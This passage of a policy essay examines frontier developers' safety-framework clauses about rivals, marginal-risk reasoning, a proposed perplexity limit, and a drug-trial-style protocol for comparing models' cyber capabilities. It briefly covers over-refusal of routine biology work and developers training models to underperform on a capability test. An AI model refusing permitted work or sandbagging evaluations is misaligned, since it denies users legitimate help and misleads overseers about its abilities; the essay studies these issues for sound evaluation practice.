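OpenAI has the most explicit clause about rivals. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards "more protective". OpenAI (2026) still described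 the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development if it couldn't establish adequate protections before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By version 2.2, in May 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little risk. In that case, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, now covers the subject in its own appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", and separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's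 own safety roadmap.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition was broader because it would not require a rival to release anything dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists version 3.0 of that framework, from September 2025, and version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from July.

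Meta's framework rated a model's danger by whether it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. A rival's release could therefore lower the rating of an unchanged Meta model, because an ability is no longer unique once a second model has it.

In each case, the company decides whether the condition has been met. None of these clauses specifies a test configuration like those in the EU Code, such as whether the rival's filters should be on or which harness each model should use. Outside checks are also limited. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that OpenAI's framework required regular third-party audits of its security controls, that Google DeepMind's mentioned auditing only as an example, and that Meta's didn't mention auditing. Even an audit of security controls would not test a claim about a rival's model. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports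 but, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review of them.

OpenAI's clause would be hard to apply well even in good faith. A company that relaxed its safeguards because of the June headlines about GLM-5.2 matching Mythos would have acted on a false claim. A rival's safeguards also need testing, and competitors do some of that testing, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, so a company that finds a rival's safeguards weak may gain the evidence it needs to loosen its own.

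### The argument over marginal risk

The case for these clauses is that a safeguard does little if people can get the same ability elsewhere. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as the refusals of routine biology work that LatchBio measured. If an attacker can download an equally capable model with no filter, these refusals obstruct legitimate scientists and hardly slow the attacker. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released gpt-oss, and any bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero on Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

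The argument is strongest when the alternative is equally easy to use, and equal scores don't show that it is. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and 30 of them have the skills and hardware to run a large open-weight model. If a company removed the safeguards from an equally capable model on its website, the other 70 would gain that ability too, so the claim that the website adds no risk would be true only for the first 30.

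Critics object that each release becomes the excuse for the next. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards after each release, but doesn't prevent it from weakening them repeatedly. Suppose safeguards could be rated from 0 to 10, and two companies with the same clause are both at 8. If a third company releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4, both can drop to 5. If a fourth then releases one rated 2, both can drop to 3, which is still more protective than the fourth company but much less protective than where they started.

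OpenAI's condition about overall risk should slow this down, but each adjustment is judged against a world that the previous release has already made more dangerous, so a series of small increases in risk could each meet the condition.

A second invented example shows why developers can get stuck. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 0.2% when two developers both have good safeguards, 1% when one of them drops its safeguards, and 1.1% when both do. Once the first has dropped its safeguards, the second can truthfully say that its own reduce the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. After both have dropped them, either can use the same argument against restoring its own, even though the risk would fall by more than four-fifths if both restored them.

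Marginal risk is therefore useful for judging what one company's decision changes, but it can't show whether total risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to cover both, including cases where its models are dangerous but add little to the danger from others. Reporting total risk makes it visible but doesn't oblige anyone to reduce it.

Another remedy is to fix the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the second of its three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if the model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. No later release by a rival can raise that baseline. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful for measuring what a new model adds, since attackers in 2026 have much better tools than they had in 2021. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's lowest tier instead includes help "equivalent to publicly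 available resources", a standard that shifts as those resources improve.

### A shared limit measured by perplexity

A limit that applied to every company would avoid the problem of each waiting for the others. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick.

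Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

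The measure doesn't require the model to complete a task, so it avoids several problems in earlier comparisons. The model has nothing to refuse, needs no harness and can't run out of tokens halfway through.

A measure that avoids the harness, such as perplexity, also misses what the harness adds. GPT-4 Turbo was far better at finding software flaws with Project Zero's Naptime harness than without it, but its perplexity would have been the same in both cases.

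Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep using it to improve its models.

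A limit would also give companies a reason to game the test by making their models look weak, whereas they normally want high benchmark scores. A developer could train a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities intact.

Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. To compare them with OpenAI's, the companies would need to test their models on the same text and correct for how each model divides it into tokens. Suppose two models each give a 100-word passage a total probability of $10^{-100}$. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities are 10 and about 4.6, even though they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring prediction per character would remove that difference.

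## A protocol for a fair comparison

The EU Code allows a new model to match a reference model "within a negligible margin of error" but lets the developer decide what is negligible. Drug companies make a similar claim when they say a new drug is no worse than the standard one, and regulators want the margin stated as a number before the trial starts.

Suppose a company wants to replace an injection with a pill. The pill only has to work nearly as well, so the company runs a non-inferiority trial. It first sets the margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as "no worse", at 10 percentage points. In the trial, the pill's cure rate is 2 points lower than the injection's. If the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points worse to 3 points better, the pill passes. If it runs from 15 points worse to 11 points better, the pill fails, because a shortfall of more than 10 points is still plausible.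 To show that the two drugs are equivalent, the company needs the whole interval to fall within the margin in both directions.

The margin must be smaller than the standard drug's benefit, or a useless pill could pass as non-inferior. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, gives the example of a drug that beats a placebo by an estimated 10 to 16 points. A margin of 4 points would preserve at least 60% of the smallest likely benefit.

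A claim that an open model has caught up with a closed one has the same form. A claim that a new model adds no danger reverses the direction, so the margin limits how much more capable the new model may be than the reference.

### Why a bad test tends to end in a tie

Noise, easy tasks and patients who stop taking their drug can all make unequal treatments look equal.

A small trial often misses even a large difference, and a careless author may then report that the treatments did equally well. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns against this mistake. If the margin for a tie is fixed in advance, a small trial will probably fail to show one, because its confidence interval will be wide enough to cross the margin. A sponsor that wants to prove a tie therefore has to pay for a more precise test.

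Marking errors can shrink the measured gap, and a margin doesn't correct for that. If a grader marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right, true scores of 80% and 48% become 74% and 48%, and the gap falls from 32 points to 26. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science [NAAIMES], 2026) recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a sample of answers.

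Easy tasks have a similar effect. Suppose the same two models take a test of 100 tasks, 80 of which are so easy that both models solve them. They then score 96% and about 90%, and the weaker model could pass as "no worse" with a margin of 10 percentage points. Repeating the test would make the scores more precise, but the result would still be misleading.

This test lacks assay sensitivity, as did the exploit demonstration that every model in Anthropic's comparison reproduced. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, points out that a trial that finds a difference has shown its sensitivity. A trial that finds no difference may have compared two effective drugs or been badly designed. Sponsors who hope for that result also have less reason to fix design faults that could hide a difference.

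The guideline's best remedy is a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the standard drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect a real effect. Doctors often can't justify giving a placebo to patients who need treatment, but AI testers can add a model known to be weaker for the price of running it.

Non-adherence, when patients don't take the drug assigned to them, can also make unequal drugs look equal. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, report that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's drug, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug rises from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. But if patients on the new drug stop and take nothing, the new drug looks worse than it is.

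Scoring refusals as zero works like this exception, because it lowers the refusing model's score. Rerouting, as when Fable 5 passes a task to Opus 4.8, is closer to switching drugs.

### Deciding in advance how a refusal counts

Trial statisticians call the exact quantity they want to measure the estimand. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) asks investigators to define it before they design the trial, including what happens to the results of patients who stop treatment or take something else. It describes five strategies, each of which has a counterpart for refusals:

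| Strategy | A patient who stops treatment | A model that refuses a task |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome anyway | Score whatever answer the user ends up with, even from a fallback model |
| Composite | Count stopping as a failure | Score the refusal as zero |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if the patient had continued | Estimate the score if the model had not refused |
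| While on treatment | Use the results up to that point | Credit the steps completed before the refusal |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who could tolerate the drug | Compare only tasks that neither model would refuse |

The hypothetical strategy suits the question of how capable a model is, and testing a version without refusals can replace the estimate with a measurement. The composite strategy suits the question of what an ordinary user gets, unless the service reroutes requests, in which case the treatment policy strategy is more accurate. But the European Medicines Agency advises against the treatment policy strategy when patients switch to the drug under comparison, and comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 raises the same problem because requests are rerouted from one to the other.

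The last strategy, which compares the models only on tasks that both attempt, is easier to apply in AI testing than in drug trials. A patient in a drug trial usually receives only one of the drugs, so nobody can observe who would have tolerated both. AI testers can give every task to both models and see which ones both attempt, though this may vary between runs. The result applies only to those tasks, but both models are scored on the same set, unlike when testers drop each model's refusals separately.

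### Drift from one comparison to the next

A series of well-run trials can still lead to a worse standard treatment. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior drug can become the standard the next drug is tested against. If every trial allows a loss of 4 points, the fifth new drug could be 20 points worse than the original without failing a trial. Non-adherence increases this risk. In a simulation that Mo and colleagues describe, 30% of patients in each group switched drugs, and a drug 40% less effective than the original standard had a 7% chance of becoming the new standard after four trials.

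According to *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks*, comparing every new drug with the same high-quality one would prevent biocreep. In AI, biocreep can occur when each release only has to be about as safe as the last, so that models gradually become more dangerous. Testers can detect this by including one old model in every comparison. That model will eventually be too weak to be informative, so they should add a newer one before retiring the old one.

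Investigators also register trials publicly in advance, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Some AI researchers have adopted similar practices. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a margin of two percentage points of accuracy before its tests and cited drug regulators' practice.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

A comparison from spring 2026 shows how much these rules matter. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

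| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level narrow tasks | 71.4% | 68.6% | Not given |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, complete runs | None | None | 3 of 10 |

The Last Ones is the 32-step corporate network, and Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

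The expert tasks could distinguish strong models from weaker ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores of 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, well below GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had put Mythos at 73% on expert tasks a few weeks earlier. Mythos's published score then changed by more than GPT-5.5's lead over it, perhaps because the tasks or runs differed.

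All four scores in the April comparison are consistent with 21 tasks run five times each. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos in 105 runs each. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference from 9.5 percentage points behind Mythos to 15 points ahead. OpenAI could say that GPT-5.5 was no worse than Mythos if the margin allowed a deficit of 10 points, but not if it allowed only 9. Anyone who chose the margin after seeing the scores could therefore reach either conclusion.

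The true interval is probably wider, since a model that solves a task once is likely to solve it again, and repeated runs provide little information about performance on other tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards agency, propose statistical models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores.

The network results are much less precise. If two models each complete 3 runs in 10, the best estimate of the difference is zero, but the 95% interval around it extends by roughly

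$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10}} \approx 0.40$$

or 40 percentage points either way. The approximation is crude with so few runs, but the size is about right. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.96^2}{0.10^2} \approx 160$$

runs of each model. At the $85 AISI paid for a full run with Opus 4.6, 160 runs would cost about $14,000. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so its runs could cost around $68,000.

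Even the newer version's lead over GPT-5.5, 6 runs to 3, has an interval from about 12 points behind to 72 points ahead. The newer version also completed the Cooling Tower network three times, which makes a real lead more likely because no other model had completed it.

Counting the steps a model completes, as AISI does, gives more information per run than recording a pass or fail. The first version of Mythos averaged 22 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The European Medicines Agency likewise advises against reducing a continuous measurement to success or failure. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, which should reduce the cost of testing.

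Epoch AI's June review of about fifteen cyber benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. Some of the benchmark results for Mythos came from an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's partners received a stronger one. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show much of a gap. The answer depended on the skill as well:

| Skill | Evidence | GPT-5.5 against Mythos Preview |
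|---|---|---|
| Isolated expert tasks | AISI's narrow tasks | No reliable difference from the first version |
| Long network attacks | AISI's two networks | Newer version probably ahead |
| Writing exploits | Epoch's index | Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend, GPT-5.5 about 3 |
| Finding unknown flaws | No benchmark with enough room at the top | Unknown |

To study flaw-finding, Epoch looked at security records. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, so heavier spending could explain the rise. A drug trial that introduced a new drug and a higher dose together would have the same problem.

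GPT-5.5 therefore roughly matched an early Mythos Preview on isolated tasks but trailed the released version at writing exploits. The headline was accurate for some of AISI's tests but too broad as a comparison of the two models.

### Eight rules

AI testing has no settled equivalent of the drug guidelines. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". The NAAIMES guidance does not cover safeguard tests or the interpretation of results, and it leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents. The protocol below combines existing AI guidance and proposals with rules inferred from drug trials.

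| Rule | Existing AI practice or proposal | Inferred from drug trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | NAAIMES: define the objective first | Decide how interruptions count |
| 2. Name the version and safeguards | Bowen and colleagues: test with and without safeguards | Test both models in the same period |
| 3. Report refusals separately | LatchBio: separate model refusals from filter blocks | Compare their pattern between models |
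| 4. Use a shared harness and each model's best | OpenAI: use either, clearly labelled | Give each treatment in a suitable form |
| 5. Match effort and plot score against budget | NAAIMES: record each change; AISI: plot score against tokens | Test several doses of both drugs |
| 6. Include a task known to separate models | NAAIMES: avoid saturated benchmarks | Add a third group with a predictable result |
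| 7. Fix the tasks and margin in advance | CAISI: choose the benchmarks first | Register a numerical margin |
| 8. Let an outsider check the setup | METR and others reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | Little precedent for review by a rival |

1. State the question. "GPT-5.5 matches Mythos" leaves out the skill and the conditions. A testable version would ask whether GPT-5.5, with its filters off and 100 million tokens per run, completes The Last Ones at least as often as a named version of Mythos Preview, with a margin of 10 points. This stops a sponsor from deciding afterwards which of several scores answers the question. It costs almost nothing, but the sponsor has to settle for a narrower claim.

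2. Name the exact version and safeguards. The report should give each model's version and test dates, say which filters were on, and say whether another model could answer in its place. This prevents readers from applying an early version's score to its successor. The main cost is that testers depend on the developer's cooperation. DigitalToday reports that after OpenAI patched a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, a configuration problem prevented a final check of the fix.

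3. Report refusals separately. For each model, testers should publish how many tasks it refused, how many a filter blocked, and the score under more than one way of counting them. A ranking that holds under every reasonable rule doesn't depend on refusals. Counting them takes little effort, but measuring the ability behind them may require the developer to train a special version.

4. Run both models in a shared harness, then run each in its best one. The first test removes the advantage of better software, and the second reveals whether the shared harness suited one model poorly. This at least doubles the number of runs, and finding the best harness for an unfamiliar model can take weeks of engineering. If the two tests disagree, the report should give both results.

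5. Match the elicitation effort and publish the score at several token budgets. Testers should spend similar time and money on improving each model's setup, which removes the equivalent of giving the rival drug at too low a dose. NAAIMES warns that elicitation can also fit a setup too closely to the test, so the improvement work should use separate practice tasks. Large budgets are expensive and can make a test too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it limits narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without the limit are too high to measure differences.

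6. Include tasks that are known to separate models. If a weaker model scores as well as the other two, the test can't support a claim of parity. AISLE's FreeBSD function would have failed this check. The known difference should be about as large as the margin, because a test can separate a strong model from a very weak one and still be too easy for two strong ones, as AISI's longest narrow tasks were for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The cost is the extra runs and the regular work of writing harder tasks.

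7. Fix the tasks, scoring and margin before testing, and list every planned comparison. This removes the freedom to choose a convenient margin and exposes results that the sponsor never publishes. Strict margins are expensive. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of test items needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving it takes four times as many. Sponsors may therefore prefer wide ones, a problem that *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* also raises for drugs. If nobody has agreed on a margin, testers can follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) and report the tightest one the data support. For 3 runs in 10 against 3 in 10, that is about 34 points. (It is less than 40 because this kind of test conventionally uses a 90% interval.)

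8. Let an independent party or the rival's developer check the setup. The rival has the strongest reason to notice a missing prompt format or a harness that mishandles its model's commands. It may also use the review to delay a bad result or train for the test. Testers can limit this by setting a deadline and showing the rival the configuration and practice tasks but not the real ones. An independent reviewer avoids the conflict of interest but may know less about the model.

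A company that can't afford all eight can still follow the first three and set its tasks and margin in advance, which mostly requires planning and careful records. The extra harnesses, budgets and runs are expensive, but a government should want them before it restricts a model or accepts a claim that one adds no risk.

### Where the analogy with drugs fails

No one has agreed how much elicitation is enough, whereas doctors have a range of doses they consider safe and effective for a drug. On AISI's networks, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. Testers can choose budgets to match the threat, such as what a small criminal group or a government could afford, and compare the models at each. If one model leads at every budget, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of budget. If the lead changes, a single ranking would be misleading, and testers should report where the lead changes.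 The FDA guideline similarly suggests testing several doses of both drugs when nobody knows their relative strength.

A drug trial estimates an average effect, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities often looks for a ceiling, the most a model can do under good conditions. An attacker who can check the results may need only one success. Consider two models that succeed in 2% and 10% of attempts:

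| Attempts per task | Weaker model succeeds at least once | Stronger model succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 87% | Almost 100% |

The gap is 8 points with one attempt, 47 with ten and 13 with a hundred. Testers can still use the methods from drug trials if they define the outcome as at least one success in a stated number of attempts. They can't prove that they have found a model's ceiling, because a better harness might raise it. A claim that two ceilings are equal is therefore only as reliable as the weaker of the two searches for them.

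Test tasks can leak into a model's training data, a problem with no close equivalent in medicine. If tasks leak to both models, the test can become too easy to show a difference between them. Private tasks such as CAISI's PortBench reduce the problem, and an independent body could inspect them for outsiders who can't see them. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, but it will first focus on models that interpret images.

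Models also change much faster than drugs, so the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time a careful comparison is ready. The result still holds for the old version, but testers should state in the report when the comparison needs repeating. They should run both models during the same few weeks rather than compare a new score with one from an old report. For similar reasons, the FDA guideline allows comparisons with past patients only in unusual circumstances. Rerunning a small set of reference tasks whenever a model changes would show whether a full retest is worthwhile.

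Finally, some results are too dangerous to publish in full, such as a working exploit for unpatched software or a method for evading DNA screening. Testers can still publish the margin, the model versions, the harness settings, the number of runs and refusals, and the confidence interval, and give the tasks and transcripts to approved reviewers. A tester can prove that it fixed the plan in advance by depositing the plan with one of those reviewers or publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan.
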